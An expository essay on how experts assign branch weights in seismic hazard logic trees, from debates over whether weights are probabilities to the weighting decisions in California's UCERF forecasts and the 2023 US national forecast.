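In a 2011 paper subtitled "Summing Up to One Is Not Enough", Scherbaum and Kuehn define a weight as the expert's degree of belief that a model is the one that should be used. Hazard calculations treat these weights as probabilities, so the weights must obey the axioms of probability. Some analysts instead grade each model on its own merits and divide each grade by the total. The resulting numbers sum to 1 but are not probabilities, because nobody has compared the models with one another.

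Runge and Scherbaum (2012), in *The Quantification of Consistent Subjective Logic Tree Branch Weights for PSHA*, add that using grades as weights, after scaling them to sum to 1, can make the results look more robust than they are. Suppose an analyst grades five models 9, 8, 8, 7 and 6 out of 10, which gives weights of 0.24, 0.21, 0.21, 0.18 and 0.16. A colleague who ranks the models in the opposite order would also get weights near 0.2, so their weighted averages of the models' results would hardly differ, and both might conclude that the weights do not matter. But if asked directly, the first analyst might have given the top model a 0.5 chance of being the right one to use.

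Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, defended the use of weights as probabilities. He concedes that no model is true, so a weight cannot be the probability that a model is true. But some models are better than others. If a weight is the probability that a model is the best of those considered, the branches are mutually exclusive and exhaustive by definition, because exactly one must be the best. The objection from the axioms of probability then no longer applies.

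The logic is sound, but it moves the problem from the weights to the probabilities they multiply. If Hᵢ means "model i is the best on the tree", the theorem requires the chance of an earthquake given Hᵢ. Forecasters use model i's own forecast instead. The two are equal only if the best model is also good enough to believe. If all the models had the wrong boundaries off Tohoku, even the best would have included no M 9 earthquake there.

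Musson's reading also requires specifying what a model is best for. Zanetti and colleagues cite work by the Italian engineer Giuseppe Grandori and his colleagues, who found that which of two models is more reliable can depend on whether they are used to estimate the shaking expected about once in 50 years or once in 475 years. UCERF3's broad and fine maps of off-fault earthquakes could be an example, since they may suit different uses. A tree with a single set of weights cannot reflect such differences.

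Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, reject the interpretation of branch weights as probabilities, using an example with coins. Tim has two biased coins, which land heads with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. Tom has three, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. If a boy is chosen at random before each toss, and then one of his coins, Tim's coins have weights of 1/4 each and Tom's 1/6 each. The weighted average probability of heads is 0.54, so over many tosses about 54 percent will land heads.

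Now suppose that one boy tosses the same coin every time, and nobody knows which coin it is. The long-run share of heads will be 30, 40, 70 or 80 percent, not 54. Marzocchi and colleagues think a logic tree is like this second game, because the correct model of the Earth does not change from one earthquake to the next. They therefore treat the branches as a sample of what reasonable modellers might conclude, and say that the weights no longer have a specific probabilistic meaning.

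Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief can accept all of this and still use the 0.54. A ticket that pays a dollar if the next toss is heads has a fair price of 54 cents, whether or not the coin will change later. A forecast for one fault over one 30-year period is closer to a single toss than to a long series. The average is misleading when someone treats it as a long-run frequency, for example to test it against centuries of shaking.

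Disagreements over weights also have practical consequences. Motaghed, Eftekhari and colleagues (2023), in *Logic tree branches' weights in the probabilistic seismic hazard analysis*, calculated the earthquake hazard at a site in Tehran using several methods of choosing and weighting models of ground shaking. The shaking that common buildings would have to withstand varied by up to 50 percent between methods.

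### Can anyone measure a degree of belief?

The American engineering geologist Ellis Krinitzsky objected to putting numbers on belief. In *Problems with Logic Trees in Earthquake Hazard Evaluation* (1995), he accepted logic trees for comparing the costs of specific outcomes. He thought they failed when engineers used them to decide how much shaking to design for, because the weights stand for degrees of belief, which are personal and impossible to pin down. If so, an average calculated with those weights is no more reliable than the weights themselves.

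Krinitzsky's evidence was how widely experts disagree. His published lecture, *Earthquake Probability in Engineering*, describes a 1975 study in which David Okrent gave seven leading experts the same geological reports on eleven nuclear power plant sites and asked how strongly the ground would shake at two low annual probabilities. At ten of the sites, the highest estimate of acceleration was 8 to 10 times the lowest. In a 1979 survey by Eguchi and colleagues, 14 experts worked from published maps of faults in California and neighbouring states. They roughly agreed on the lengths of sections of the San Andreas fault, but their slip rates for it differed by factors of up to 4, and by up to 15 for less well-known faults.

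The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that a person's choices between bets reveal a degree of belief. Runge, Scherbaum and Riggelsen, in *Quantification of Expert Knowledge for PSHA Using Graphical Tools*, give a simple example. An expert chooses whether to win a prize if some event A happens or if a fair die shows a six. An expert who prefers the die must think that A has a probability below 1/6. The questioner then changes the odds of the alternative bet until the expert no longer cares which one to take, which gives the probability as closely as the expert can state it.

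Bets also show why beliefs should obey the axioms. An expert who gives each of two rival models a probability of 0.6 should be willing to pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the first model is right, and $60 for the same ticket on the second. Together the tickets cost $120 and pay at most $100, so the expert loses money whatever happens.

This answers the claim that nobody can measure belief. The surveys do not support that claim, since people can disagree widely while each holds a definite view. But bets on models are never settled. Runge and colleagues ask the expert to suppose that the model to use is already known and that someone will reveal it tomorrow. In reality nobody ever will, so the expert loses nothing by answering carelessly.

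Krinitzsky's evidence better supports the view that an expert's belief can be poor. One or more of Eguchi's experts put the depth of the San Andreas fault at 40 kilometres, although small earthquakes there were known to stop at about half that depth. Krinitzsky would have replaced the panel with one good field study by a competent geologist. That is a strong proposal for finding the length of a fault, but it does not help much with the choice between Poisson and BPT, which would take thousands of years of earthquakes to settle. A report on questioning experts, hosted by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), justifies the practice on the grounds that the scales of time and space in the earth sciences are usually too large for anyone to collect enough data to calculate a frequency.

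### Seventy percent, plus or minus ten

In 1999, a working group of more than 100 scientists estimated a 70 percent chance, plus or minus 10, of an earthquake of M 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay region before 2030, according to USGS's *Calculating the Earthquake Odds*. In 2003, the statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark asked what that statement could mean. Minimally Sufficient's *What is the chance of an earthquake* (2018), a blog post from a statistics reading group, goes through their argument.

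Freedman and Stark try the standard meanings of probability in turn. Counting equally likely outcomes works for dice, but earthquakes have no such symmetry, and having only two possible outcomes, an earthquake or none, does not make them equally likely. Counting heads over many tosses works for coins, but the years from 2000 to 2030 will happen only once. The 70 percent could instead express the working group's beliefs, but then the public needs a reason to adopt them. In his lecture notes, *P-values, Probability, Priors, Rabbits, Quantifauxcation, and Cargo-Cult Statistics*, Stark asks, "why should I care about your subjective probability?" He and Freedman favour treating the number as a property of the model. The model combines observations, physics and educated guesses, and its probabilities may or may not correspond to anything in the world.

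Subjectivists have a fairly good answer to the complaint that the forecast period will not repeat. A bet on an earthquake before 2030 needs no repetition and, unlike a bet on a model, will be settled by a known date. If asked why anyone else should care about an expert's beliefs, they can reply that people routinely rely on the beliefs of those who know more, such as doctors. But patients trust doctors partly because of their record, and no group has made enough 30-year earthquake forecasts to have one.

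The "plus or minus 10" needs justifying, since it seems to be a probability of a probability. Marzocchi and colleagues quote an answer from the committee behind the main US guidelines on hazard studies. If a probability is the long-run frequency of similar events, that frequency is a fact one can be unsure about, so it makes sense to give a range of beliefs about it. The 70 percent is then the best guess of the frequency, and the 10 is how uncertain that guess is.

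The next working group lowered the best guess to 62 percent for 2003 to 2032, as USGS reported. By 2014 it was back up to 72 percent for the period before 2043, according to USGS's *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016). No earthquake of M 6.7 struck the region between the first and last of these forecasts. The changes came mostly from new data and new models, as one would expect if the number describes the forecasters' knowledge.

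Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017), in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, argue that the frequencies of past earthquakes are not probabilities unless a random process produces earthquakes, and that nobody has shown that one does. Musson had suggested checking a hazard estimate by simulating many possible futures, but the three call this circular because the simulation assumes such a process. They also regard the use of expert opinion as a sign that PSHA is not science. They note that nobody needs a panel of experts to apply Newton's law of gravitation, since a student and a Nobel laureate will get the same force from the same data.

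A subjectivist can assign probabilities to earthquakes even if they are not random, because a person can be uncertain about something already determined. The comparison with gravity is also a little unfair. Physicists do not need to poll one another about Newton's law because the data settled it long ago, but engineers have to choose a design strength now. An engineer who picks one model instead of weighting several has in effect given it a weight of 1. Mulargia and colleagues would rather that owners, engineers and officials admit how little they know and share responsibility for the decision, starting with the weakest buildings. That is sensible advice, but an insurer would still need a numerical estimate of the risk to set a premium.

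### Votes, questionnaires and bets

The quickest way to get weights from a group is an open vote in which each model's share of the votes becomes its weight. This loses information even if everyone is honest. If all ten members of a panel think BPT has a 60 percent chance of being the better model, all ten will vote for it, and it will get a weight of 1. Asking each member for a full set of weights and averaging them helps, but people who have just heard a confident colleague say "0.8" tend to stay close to that figure, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

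Krinitzsky's lecture describes a case in which experts refused to change their minds. In 1977 the NRC shut down a General Electric test reactor at Vallecitos, near San Francisco, after a USGS geologist mapped a fault about 60 metres away. The company's consultants said the feature was a landslide. They later found signs of similar movement in a trench on the other side of the reactor, but held to their view. The dispute lasted five years, until one of the consultants testified that no fault movement could break the thick concrete slab under the reactor. By then there was no market for the reactor's products. Krinitzsky blames strong personalities, anchoring and pressure to conform. This was a legal dispute with money at stake, so it probably shows these influences at their worst.

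Polling experts by questionnaire prevents a dominant expert from swaying the others, but it also prevents them from correcting each other's mistakes. In 1980 Krinitzsky asked practitioners how hard the ground would shake at a site 150 kilometres from the source of an M 7.5 earthquake in the New Madrid zone, in the central United States. The 18 usable replies ranged from 0.03 to 0.5 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The site was a real dam in Mississippi, where the New Madrid earthquakes of 1811 and 1812 had caused strong shaking, yet three of the experts gave 0.05 g or less, a level people barely notice. They had used formulas for the western United States, where shaking fades much faster with distance, an error that a short conversation would have exposed.

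In the Delphi method, the organisers send round the experts' anonymous answers and let everyone revise their own. Researchers first used it to pool opinions on the possible outcomes of a nuclear war. UCERF3's developers polled their experts, and Japan's Earthquake Research Committee has used questionnaires.

An expert's weights can be inconsistent with one another, whether they are collected by a vote or a questionnaire. Runge and Scherbaum designed a computer program to address this problem. The expert sees a few models at a time and gives only their relative weights. Suppose the expert considers model A twice as likely as B to be the right one, and B twice as likely as C. Then A should be four times as likely as C, giving weights of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. If the expert says that A is only twice as likely as C, the answers conflict. The program calculates the consistent weights that best fit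 all the answers. One simple compromise here would be 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. The program also uses the amount of conflict to estimate how much confidence the weights deserve, and selects each new question to be as informative as possible.

However, an expert's beliefs can be consistent with one another and still be wrong, as they would be if the expert were certain that the Earth is flat. Runge and colleagues also left open whether their earlier betting tools would help experts in practice.

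The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed a method, which Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) call the Classical Model, for testing experts' judgement. Along with the main questions, the organisers ask questions from the experts' own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. An expert might give a range for each quantity that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. Over 20 questions, about 18 of the true values should fall inside the ranges. An expert who manages only 11 is overconfident. Since anyone can achieve this with ranges too wide to be useful, a second score rewards narrow ranges. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, explain that the two scores together set each expert's weight, and warn that the method is fairly demanding to carry out.

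These weights apply to the experts, and the organisers use them to average the experts' opinions. If one expert gives BPT a weight of 0.8 and another gives it 0.4, equal weighting produces 0.6. If the first expert gets three quarters of the weight because of better scores, the result is 0.7. Suitable test questions are hard to find for earthquake forecasts because, as Zanetti and colleagues note, strong earthquakes are rare and the records are short. An expert could do well on questions about small earthquakes and still be a poor judge of whether a rupture can jump between two faults.

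### The SSHAC process

The standard procedure for nuclear power plants and similar sites comes from the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), a US panel whose guidelines the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued in 1997. About 15 years later, the NRC added practical advice based on completed studies. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) revised that advice.

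SSHAC gives the participants separate roles. Proponents argue for a model, usually their own. Evaluators judge all the models, and an integrator turns the judgements into one set of weights. A scientist can be both a proponent and an evaluator, but must stop advocating when evaluating. This directly addresses the kind of behaviour seen at Vallecitos.

The guidelines define four levels of study, and the effort increases with each:

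- At Level 1, a small team reviews the literature and sets the weights itself.
- At Level 2, the team also contacts proponents and other specialists to ask about their models and data.
- At Level 3, it brings them together in workshops to debate the evidence in front of the team.
- At Level 4, a panel of evaluators makes separate assessments, and a facilitator runs the discussion and combines the results.

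A study at any level aims to represent the "center, the body, and the range" of the views that informed specialists would hold if they carried out the study themselves. The center is the best estimate, the body is the spread of mainstream views around it, and the range includes less likely but still credible views. Later NRC guidance uses the term "technically defensible" interpretations instead, which shifts the emphasis from who holds a view to whether the evidence can support it.

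The participants therefore do not have to agree on a model, or even on the weights. According to Zanetti and colleagues, they only need to agree that the final distribution represents them as a group, or that it represents the wider scientific community. The integrator may weight the experts equally but does not have to. If one expert in a panel of ten holds a view that only one specialist in fifty shares, equal weighting gives that view a weight of 0.1, rather than the 0.02 that would match its share of the community.

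A SSHAC weight is partly a measurement of scientific opinion. Hanks and Cornell, two early supporters of PSHA, wrote in 1994 that "diverse expert opinion will become surrogate data". Critics such as Krinitzsky and Mulargia dislike this reliance on opinion most. A perfect survey of the experts would reproduce any mistake that most of them share. California's forecasters relied on segmentation for years, and a faithful survey during that time would presumably have given it most of the weight.

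Zanetti and colleagues raise another problem, which they call "no one's model". The average of many branches is not any particular expert's forecast, and perhaps nobody on the panel thinks it is the one to use. It may then be unclear who is responsible if the forecast is wrong. SSHAC insists that a named party take ownership of the results, because it had seen responsibility spread too thinly in large studies. Zanetti and colleagues also suspect that officials have a practical reason to like such averages, since it is harder to blame someone who has consulted everybody.

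### Counting one idea twice

Consulting more experts helps less if they have all learned from the same evidence. If eight of ten experts favour a low slip rate because they have read the same GPS study, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the study, and an error in it would mislead all eight. SSHAC's workshops give everyone the same data, which prevents blunders like those in the New Madrid survey but also makes the experts' judgements less independent.

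Models can overlap in the same way, and the layout of the tree can then change the answer. Runge and Scherbaum describe pruning bias, in which people start by giving every branch an equal weight and then adjust for how much they believe each one, usually by too little. As a result, an idea that occupies two branches gets more weight than it would on one.

The table shows this effect for the example fault, starting with equal weights on Poisson and BPT and then adding the lognormal model, which is nearly a copy of BPT. After 100 years without an earthquake, BPT and the lognormal model both give a probability of 0.28, while Poisson gives 0.18. Ten years after an earthquake, Poisson still gives 0.18, but the other two give less than 0.01.

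| Tree | Weight on Poisson | Average after 100 years | Average after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson and BPT, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Poisson, BPT and lognormal, equal weights | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Poisson 0.50, BPT 0.25, lognormal 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Adding the near-copy cuts the forecast for the fault that has just broken by about a third, although nobody has learned anything new about the fault. In the last row, the panel avoids this by first assigning weights to whether the time since the last earthquake matters, and then dividing the weight for "yes" between the two models of how it matters.

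This works well when it is obvious which models belong to the same family, but often it is not. In UCERF3, three of the four deformation models use GPS data and one does not. At the site in the Mojave Desert where the models imply earthquakes every 94, 113, 152 and 165 years, equal weights would give an average rate of about one earthquake every 125 years. Someone who sees the choice as geology against GPS might give the Geologic model half the weight and divide the rest among the other three, which would raise the average rate to one every 112 years. But the GPS models also use geological data and differ from one another, so neither grouping is clearly right. Marzocchi and colleagues recommend reducing the weights of strongly correlated models, but someone still has to decide how strong the correlation is.

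An analyst can also create the branches by scaling one central model up and down, instead of filling the tree with published models. The British seismologist John Douglas favours this "backbone" approach for models of ground shaking. The analyst chooses how far apart the branches are, so none of them accidentally duplicates another, and can update the weights when local data arrive. But every branch has the same shape as the central model, including anything wrong with it.

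## How California's working groups set their weights

California's forecasters have set branch weights by committee decision, by an informal poll and, most recently, by scoring models against a list of criteria. They usually explain a weight in a sentence or two, and some of their reasons have little to do with how likely the branch is to be right.

### From 1988 to UCERF2

The early working groups' biggest decisions were about what to leave out. The 1988 group did not consider a repeat of California's two largest historical earthquakes, those of 1857 and 1906 on the San Andreas fault, which in effect gave that possibility a weight of zero. The 1988 and 1990 groups also assumed complete segmentation, in which an earthquake always breaks the same stretch of fault. The 1995 and 2003 groups let neighbouring segments break together, and the 2003 group had 10,000 models for the San Francisco Bay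 region alone. Field and colleagues see the history of the working groups as a progression towards including more epistemic uncertainty.

Each of these groups covered only part of the state. That changed because an insurance crisis after the 1994 Northridge earthquake led the state legislature to create the California Earthquake Authority, a publicly managed insurer. By law, its premiums must be based on the "best available science" and may vary across the state only where the risk does. The Authority therefore needed a forecast that used the same methods statewide, and it helped pay for UCERF2 and UCERF3. As an insurer, it has an interest in the results, but its research team took part only in reviews of UCERF3, not in decisions about the branches.

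UCERF2 gave its segmented model a weight of 0.9. It used the same three aperiodicity values and weights as the Bay region group. It also gave a weight of 0.3 to the empirical model, which lowered earthquake rates to match the recent lull.

### The rise and fall of the empirical model

The 2003 group estimated that the earthquake rate in the Bay region since 1906 was about 50 percent below the rate since 1850. It suspected that the 1906 earthquake had created a "stress shadow", relieving stress on surrounding faults and delaying their next earthquakes. But its models of stress changes did not easily produce such a large drop, so the group introduced the empirical model, which took the drop directly from the earthquake record.

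The forecaster reduces each rupture's long-term rate by the observed drop and calculates a Poisson probability from the reduced rate. If the drop is 50 percent, giving this model a weight of 0.3 lowers the average long-term rate by 15 percent.

The seismologist Karen Felzer extended the model to the whole state for UCERF2 and found a drop in every area with enough data. The drop around Los Angeles was about as large as the one around San Francisco, which made a shadow from the 1906 earthquake a less likely explanation. The UCERF2 group kept the model, though it admitted that it had no preferred physical explanation for the drop.

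The recent quiet also affected UCERF2 through its map of background earthquakes, which relied heavily on recent decades. The group estimated from the historical record that California has 7.5 earthquakes of M 5 and above a year, but the finished model implied only about 5.8, mainly because of this map. According to Field and colleagues, this part of UCERF2 effectively included the empirical model already. The recent quiet therefore influenced the forecast more than the empirical model's weight of 0.3 suggests.

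For UCERF3, Felzer examined more closely the gaps in the data and the aftershocks, which can distort the comparison between periods. Significant drops in earthquake activity remained only around San Francisco, Santa Barbara and the Imperial Valley, and even these might have come from problems with the data. The working group also thought that the forecast's other time-dependent parts might produce such quiet periods without a special model. Field and colleagues report virtually no support for keeping the special model, at least until a planned model of earthquake clustering had failed to match the observations.

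Dropping the empirical model left more weight for the renewal models, which represent elastic rebound. Their total weight rose by 27 percent, to 0.8, so it must have been about 0.63 in UCERF2. That matches the UCERF2 weight not given to the empirical model (0.7) multiplied by the weight given to the segmented model (0.9).

### Who decided in UCERF3

UCERF3's committee structure was similar to UCERF2's. An Executive Committee convened experts, reviewed the options and made the final decisions on branches and weights. A Scientific Review Panel advised the committee on which models were viable and how wide a range the tree should cover. The working group held or joined about 30 workshops and meetings between December 2009 and February 2013, many open to other scientists and to users of the forecast.

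The roles were less separate than in a SSHAC study. Peter Bird, who developed the NeoKinema deformation model, and Yuehua Zeng, who developed the Zeng model, both belonged to the working group and co-wrote its reports. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field. For the deformation models, the Executive Committee convened a separate committee of experts to advise on the weights.

That committee received an assessment of how well each model fitted the geological and GPS data and matched the known motion of the tectonic plates. It also saw how much total movement each model implied and how much of it occurred between the mapped faults. Some models did well on a criterion because of how they were built. The Geologic model fits the geological slip rates exactly because it is made from them, although about 30 percent of the faults have little or no such data. NeoKinema fitted the GPS data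 best, with average misfits a third as large as those of the Zeng and averaged block models.

Committee members disagreed about how much each criterion should count, so they suggested a wide range of weights, though most trusted the geological observations more. The developers then adjusted the models further. Three meetings in early 2013, at which scientists went through the forecast fault by fault, were particularly influential. The final weights were 0.3 each for the Geologic, NeoKinema and Zeng models and 0.1 for the averaged block model, which tends to give high slip rates at the edges of its blocks that might be an artefact of the method.

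Field and colleagues explain the result as a balance between two kinds of evidence. The Geologic and Zeng models, which lean towards geology, have a combined weight of 0.6, and the other two, which lean towards GPS, have 0.4. But at the Mojave Desert site, the Zeng model's recurrence interval is much closer to the averaged block model's than to the Geologic model's. The official weights give an average rate there of about one earthquake every 119 years, compared with one every 125 years if all four models had equal weights.

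The inversion can also partly override these weights, because it departs from a model's slip rates where they conflict with other data. Field and colleagues leave open whether the best balance between geology and GPS depends on the length of the forecast.

The Executive Committee had less to go on for several other choices.

| Choice in UCERF3 | Weights | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling relation | 0.2 for each of five | All five are viable |
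| Slip pattern | 0.5 tapered, 0.5 uniform | Tapered slip fits mapped ruptures better but causes problems where faults end |
| Earthquakes of M 5 and above per year | 0.1 for 6.5, 0.6 for 7.9, 0.3 for 9.6 | The period since 1850 was probably quieter than average |
| Largest earthquake off the mapped faults | 0.1 for M 7.3, 0.8 for M 7.6, 0.1 for M 7.9 | Expert consensus |

The weights on the total rate are deliberately skewed toward higher rates, which raises the average to 8.3 earthquakes a year, above the preferred value of 7.9. Field and colleagues call both the values for the largest off-fault earthquake and their weights "somewhat subjective".

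The published tree also shows some options with a weight of zero, so that engineers studying a particular site can reconsider them. One is a model from the 2003 group in which each part of a rupture slips in proportion to its long-term slip rate. Few observations support it, and it implies that some ruptures cannot happen.

### The January 2014 poll

The weights on the four probability models came from an informal poll at a review meeting on 23 and 24 January 2014. Members of the Scientific Review Panel voted too, so some reviewers helped set the numbers they were reviewing. Field and colleagues give the following values.

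| Branch | α up to M 6.7 | α above M 7.7 | α at one point on a fault | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low aperiodicity | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Middle aperiodicity | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| High aperiodicity | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Poisson | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

On the three renewal branches, larger earthquakes recur more regularly than smaller ones. Computer simulations of fault physics show this pattern, and it makes physical sense because a small earthquake is less likely to release all the stress on its part of the fault. Earthquakes at any one point on a fault recur less regularly than a single rupture does, because many overlapping ruptures can break that point.

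UCERF2's aperiodicity values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 also applied to single points, so the comparable values in UCERF3 are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The average across the renewal branches rose from roughly 0.5 to 0.6. Compared with its predecessor, the UCERF3 working group therefore put more total weight on elastic rebound but assumed that it produces somewhat less regular earthquakes.

The logic tree includes a Poisson branch partly because some participants thought nobody had verified elastic rebound. This is an ordinary use of a logic tree, because the time since the last earthquake either affects the chance of the next one or does not.

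The group also wanted the Poisson branch because the renewal models give zero probability, just after a large rupture, to another sizeable earthquake entirely within the area that has just broken. A large earthquake might conceivably reload part of its own fault enough to cause one. Field and colleagues know of no confirmed example, and none occurs in the simulations, but they did not want the forecast to rule it out.

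The working group admits that using a Poisson branch to allow for quick repeat ruptures is "not technically correct". Branches are meant to be mutually exclusive, so a fault should follow either the renewal model or the Poisson model. A fault that usually reloads slowly but occasionally breaks again at once follows neither. Building such repeats into the renewal model would be better, but the group had no justifiable way to do so.

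The hedge has a large effect on the example fault, which has a mean interval of 150 years. Ten years after an earthquake, the Poisson model gives a 30-year probability of 0.18, and the BPT model with an aperiodicity of 0.5 gives 0.004. With weights of 0.2 on Poisson and 0.8 on BPT, the average is 0.04, about ten times the BPT figure, and nearly all of it comes from the Poisson branch. The average is not an estimate of how often faults rupture again soon after an earthquake. The same 0.2 weight also has to represent doubts about elastic rebound in general, and there is no reason one number should suit both purposes.

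Participants at the meeting also discussed whether the weights should vary between faults, since earthquakes on less active faults might recur less regularly, closer to a Poisson process. Field and colleagues do not consider this a major problem. Most of these faults have long recurrence intervals and no known date for their last earthquake, so their renewal probabilities are close to the Poisson ones anyway.

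For faults whose last rupture date is unknown, the UCERF3 working group assumed only that the rupture happened before 1875, when records became good enough to rule out a later large earthquake. Members preferred cutoff years ranging from about 1850 to 1900, and they compromised on a single year instead of adding branches to the logic tree. Tests showed that the exact year made little difference.

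### A scorecard for the 2023 forecast

For the 2023 national forecast, scientists Kaj Johnson, William Hammond and Ray Weldon reviewed the five deformation models for the western states. They scored the models on 15 measures and recommended weights.

Three of the models resemble ones in UCERF3. The Geologic and Zeng models are revised versions, and the Shen-Bird model updates NeoKinema. The other two are new. The Pollitz model represents the slow flow of hot rock beneath the crust in response to past earthquakes. The Evans model divides the western states into more than 800 rigid blocks, with every fault section on the edge of a block.

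The table shows the team's weights, its main reasons and the final weights, as Field and colleagues report them.

| Model | Review team's weight | Main reason | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geologic | 0.20 | Uses less information, much of which the other models also use | 0.26 |
| Shen-Bird | 0.25 | Did well overall | 0.32 |
| Zeng | 0.25 | Did well overall | 0.32 |
| Pollitz | 0.20 | Systematic misfits to the GPS data | 0.08 |
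| Evans | 0.10 | Many outlying slip rates, and many faults slipping in a direction that contradicts the geology | 0.02 |

The team reduced the Geologic model's weight to avoid counting the same geological evidence twice, once in that model and again in the four models that combine that evidence with GPS data.

The developers changed these weights after seeing the results. When they calculated hazard maps with the team's weights, the mean hazard in many places was far above the median, the middle value of the ranked results. They traced the problem to slip rates, since hazard generally rises in proportion to slip rate.

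The most extreme case was the King Range fault in northwestern California. The Evans model gave it a slip rate of 8.0 centimetres a year, faster than the Pacific plate moves past North America. The median of the five models was 0.014 centimetres a year. Although the Evans model had a weight of only 0.1, it contributed 0.80 centimetres a year to the weighted mean. The other four models together contributed about 0.04, which brought the weighted mean to 0.84 centimetres a year, 60 times the median.

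If the fault slips 3 metres each time it breaks, it would break about once every 21,000 years at the median slip rate and about once every 360 years at the mean rate. Using the mean would make a nearly inactive fault look fairly active because of a single model, the one the reviewers trusted least.

High outliers can raise the mean slip rate far more than low outliers can lower it. If five models have equal weights and one gives a slip rate 100 times the average of the other four, the mean is more than 20 times that average. If that model gives zero instead, the mean is only 20 percent below the average of the other four. The mean was more than twice the median on 12 percent of fault sections. The Evans model was the main cause in 64 percent of these cases and the Pollitz model in 24 percent.

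### Changing the weights to fix the average

Field and colleagues considered using the median slip rate on each fault for the best estimate of hazard, while keeping the five models on the tree to show the uncertainty. With five models, the median is the third-highest value, so it stays near the geological rate unless at least three models depart from that rate in the same direction. Using the median would have eliminated the problem on the King Range fault.

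They rejected this option because the median model would have been a sixth model for them and the forecast's users to process and document. They feared that the extra work would discourage users from exploring the differences between the deformation models, which are among the most important uncertainties in the forecast.

Members of the review panel for the whole forecast suggested replacing outlying slip rates instead. This seemed to work well, but it required extra processing and some arbitrary decisions, such as how far from the others a value must be to count as an outlier. The developers also discussed giving the models different weights in different regions, but could not settle where to draw the boundaries or what weights to use within them.

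They eventually chose what they considered the simplest approach, which was to reduce the weight of any model that both produced troublesome outliers and raised doubts about how its solution was chosen from equally good ones. These doubts arose because GPS data often allow several solutions, for example when two parallel faults lie between a pair of stations. The Zeng and Shen-Bird models deal with this by staying as close as possible to the geological rates. The Pollitz and Evans models are less constrained, and each supplied only one solution.

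Under this rule, the Evans model's weight fell from 0.1 to 0.02 and the Pollitz model's from 0.2 to 0.08. The freed weight went to the other three models in proportion to their existing weights. Their combined weight rose from 0.7 to 0.9, so each weight was multiplied by 9/7. For example, the Geologic model's weight rose from 0.20 to 0.26.

The rule identifies which models' weights to reduce but not by how much. The developers chose the amount by judgement, then compared the resulting hazard with hazard calculated from median slip rates and from several ways of removing outliers, and found the results broadly consistent. The share of fault sections with a mean more than twice the median fell from 12 to 5 percent.

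The King Range fault is still a problem because the Evans model alone now contributes 0.02 × 8.0 = 0.16 centimetres a year, 11 times the median. The model's weight would have to be less than 0.002 to bring that contribution down to the median. Replacing the one implausible slip rate would have fixed this more directly, without reducing the Evans model's influence on every other fault in the western states.

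The change also makes the weights harder to interpret. Field and colleagues describe the Evans model's 2 percent weight as a relatively low likelihood of being correct. But they reduced it from 10 percent largely to stop a few extreme values from dominating the average, and they say they cannot rule out that many of the outlying rates are closer to the truth. An impossible slip rate is evidence against a model, and the reviewers had already counted the outliers against this one. The 2 percent therefore reflects both a judgement of the model and a correction for the average's sensitivity to extreme values.

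### The dispute over classic segmentation

The developers of the 2023 forecast initially gave each of the five segmentation options a weight of 0.2, including "Classic", the strictest.

The panel that reviewed the whole 2023 forecast asked the developers to reduce the weight on Classic. The seismologist Thomas Jordan chaired the 19-member panel. He and at least three other members, Glenn Biasi, Timothy Dawson and Ray Weldon, had co-authored UCERF3. The panel also included David Schwartz, who had criticised UCERF3 for joining faults too readily, and Warner Marzocchi, who had argued against treating branch weights as probabilities.

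Field and colleagues call this reduction one of the more controversial decisions in the project. Many participants had arrived thinking that Classic should have more weight, at least outside California. But the branch produced too many moderate earthquakes for the regional total, its rupture lengths may not match those of real earthquakes, and it needed a list of exceptions.

The developers found the exceptions the most frustrating problem, because nobody could supply a reproducible rule for choosing them. Classic lets fault sections break together only if an earlier forecast had joined them or a historical earthquake had broken them together. The faults that broke in the 1992 Landers earthquake qualify for the second reason. If forecasters had applied the same rule in 1991, they would have kept those faults apart. Field and colleagues complain that this approach largely amounts to assuming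 that faults cannot break together "until nature proves us wrong".

The objection is strong, but it applies more to how the branch was built than to the idea that some faults are segmented. It would be weaker if someone found a physical feature that reliably stops ruptures.

The developers accepted the panel's advice on condition that the options at the other end of the range also received less weight. The final weights are 0.1 for no segmentation, 0.2 for low, 0.3 for middle, 0.3 for high and 0.1 for Classic. According to the paper's text, high segmentation was among the options reduced, but its weight in the tree rose from 0.2 to 0.3.

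Field and colleagues were "somewhat ambivalent" about the final weights, partly because the exact values had little effect on the mean hazard. They thought a weight of 0.1 for either extreme seemed reasonable for a single site, because nearby faults may be more or less connected than the map suggests, but that it might be too high for a study of statewide losses.

### Equal weights and inherited weights

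The remaining weights in the 2023 forecast came from advice, earlier forecasts and the lack of any reason to prefer one option over another.

| Choice in the 2023 forecast | Weights |
|---|---|
| Scaling relation | 1/6 for each of six |
| Mix of large and small earthquakes on faults (b-value) | 0.2 for each of five |
| How closely to fit the trench data | 1/3 for each of three |
| Total rate of M 5 and above | 0.13 low, 0.74 preferred, 0.13 high |
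| Largest earthquake off the mapped faults | 0.1 for M 7.3, 0.8 for M 7.6, 0.1 for M 7.9 |
| Smoothing of past earthquakes | 0.4 fixed, 0.6 adaptive |
| Method of removing aftershocks | 0.4 Gardner–Knopoff, 0.4 nearest-neighbour, 0.2 Reasenberg |

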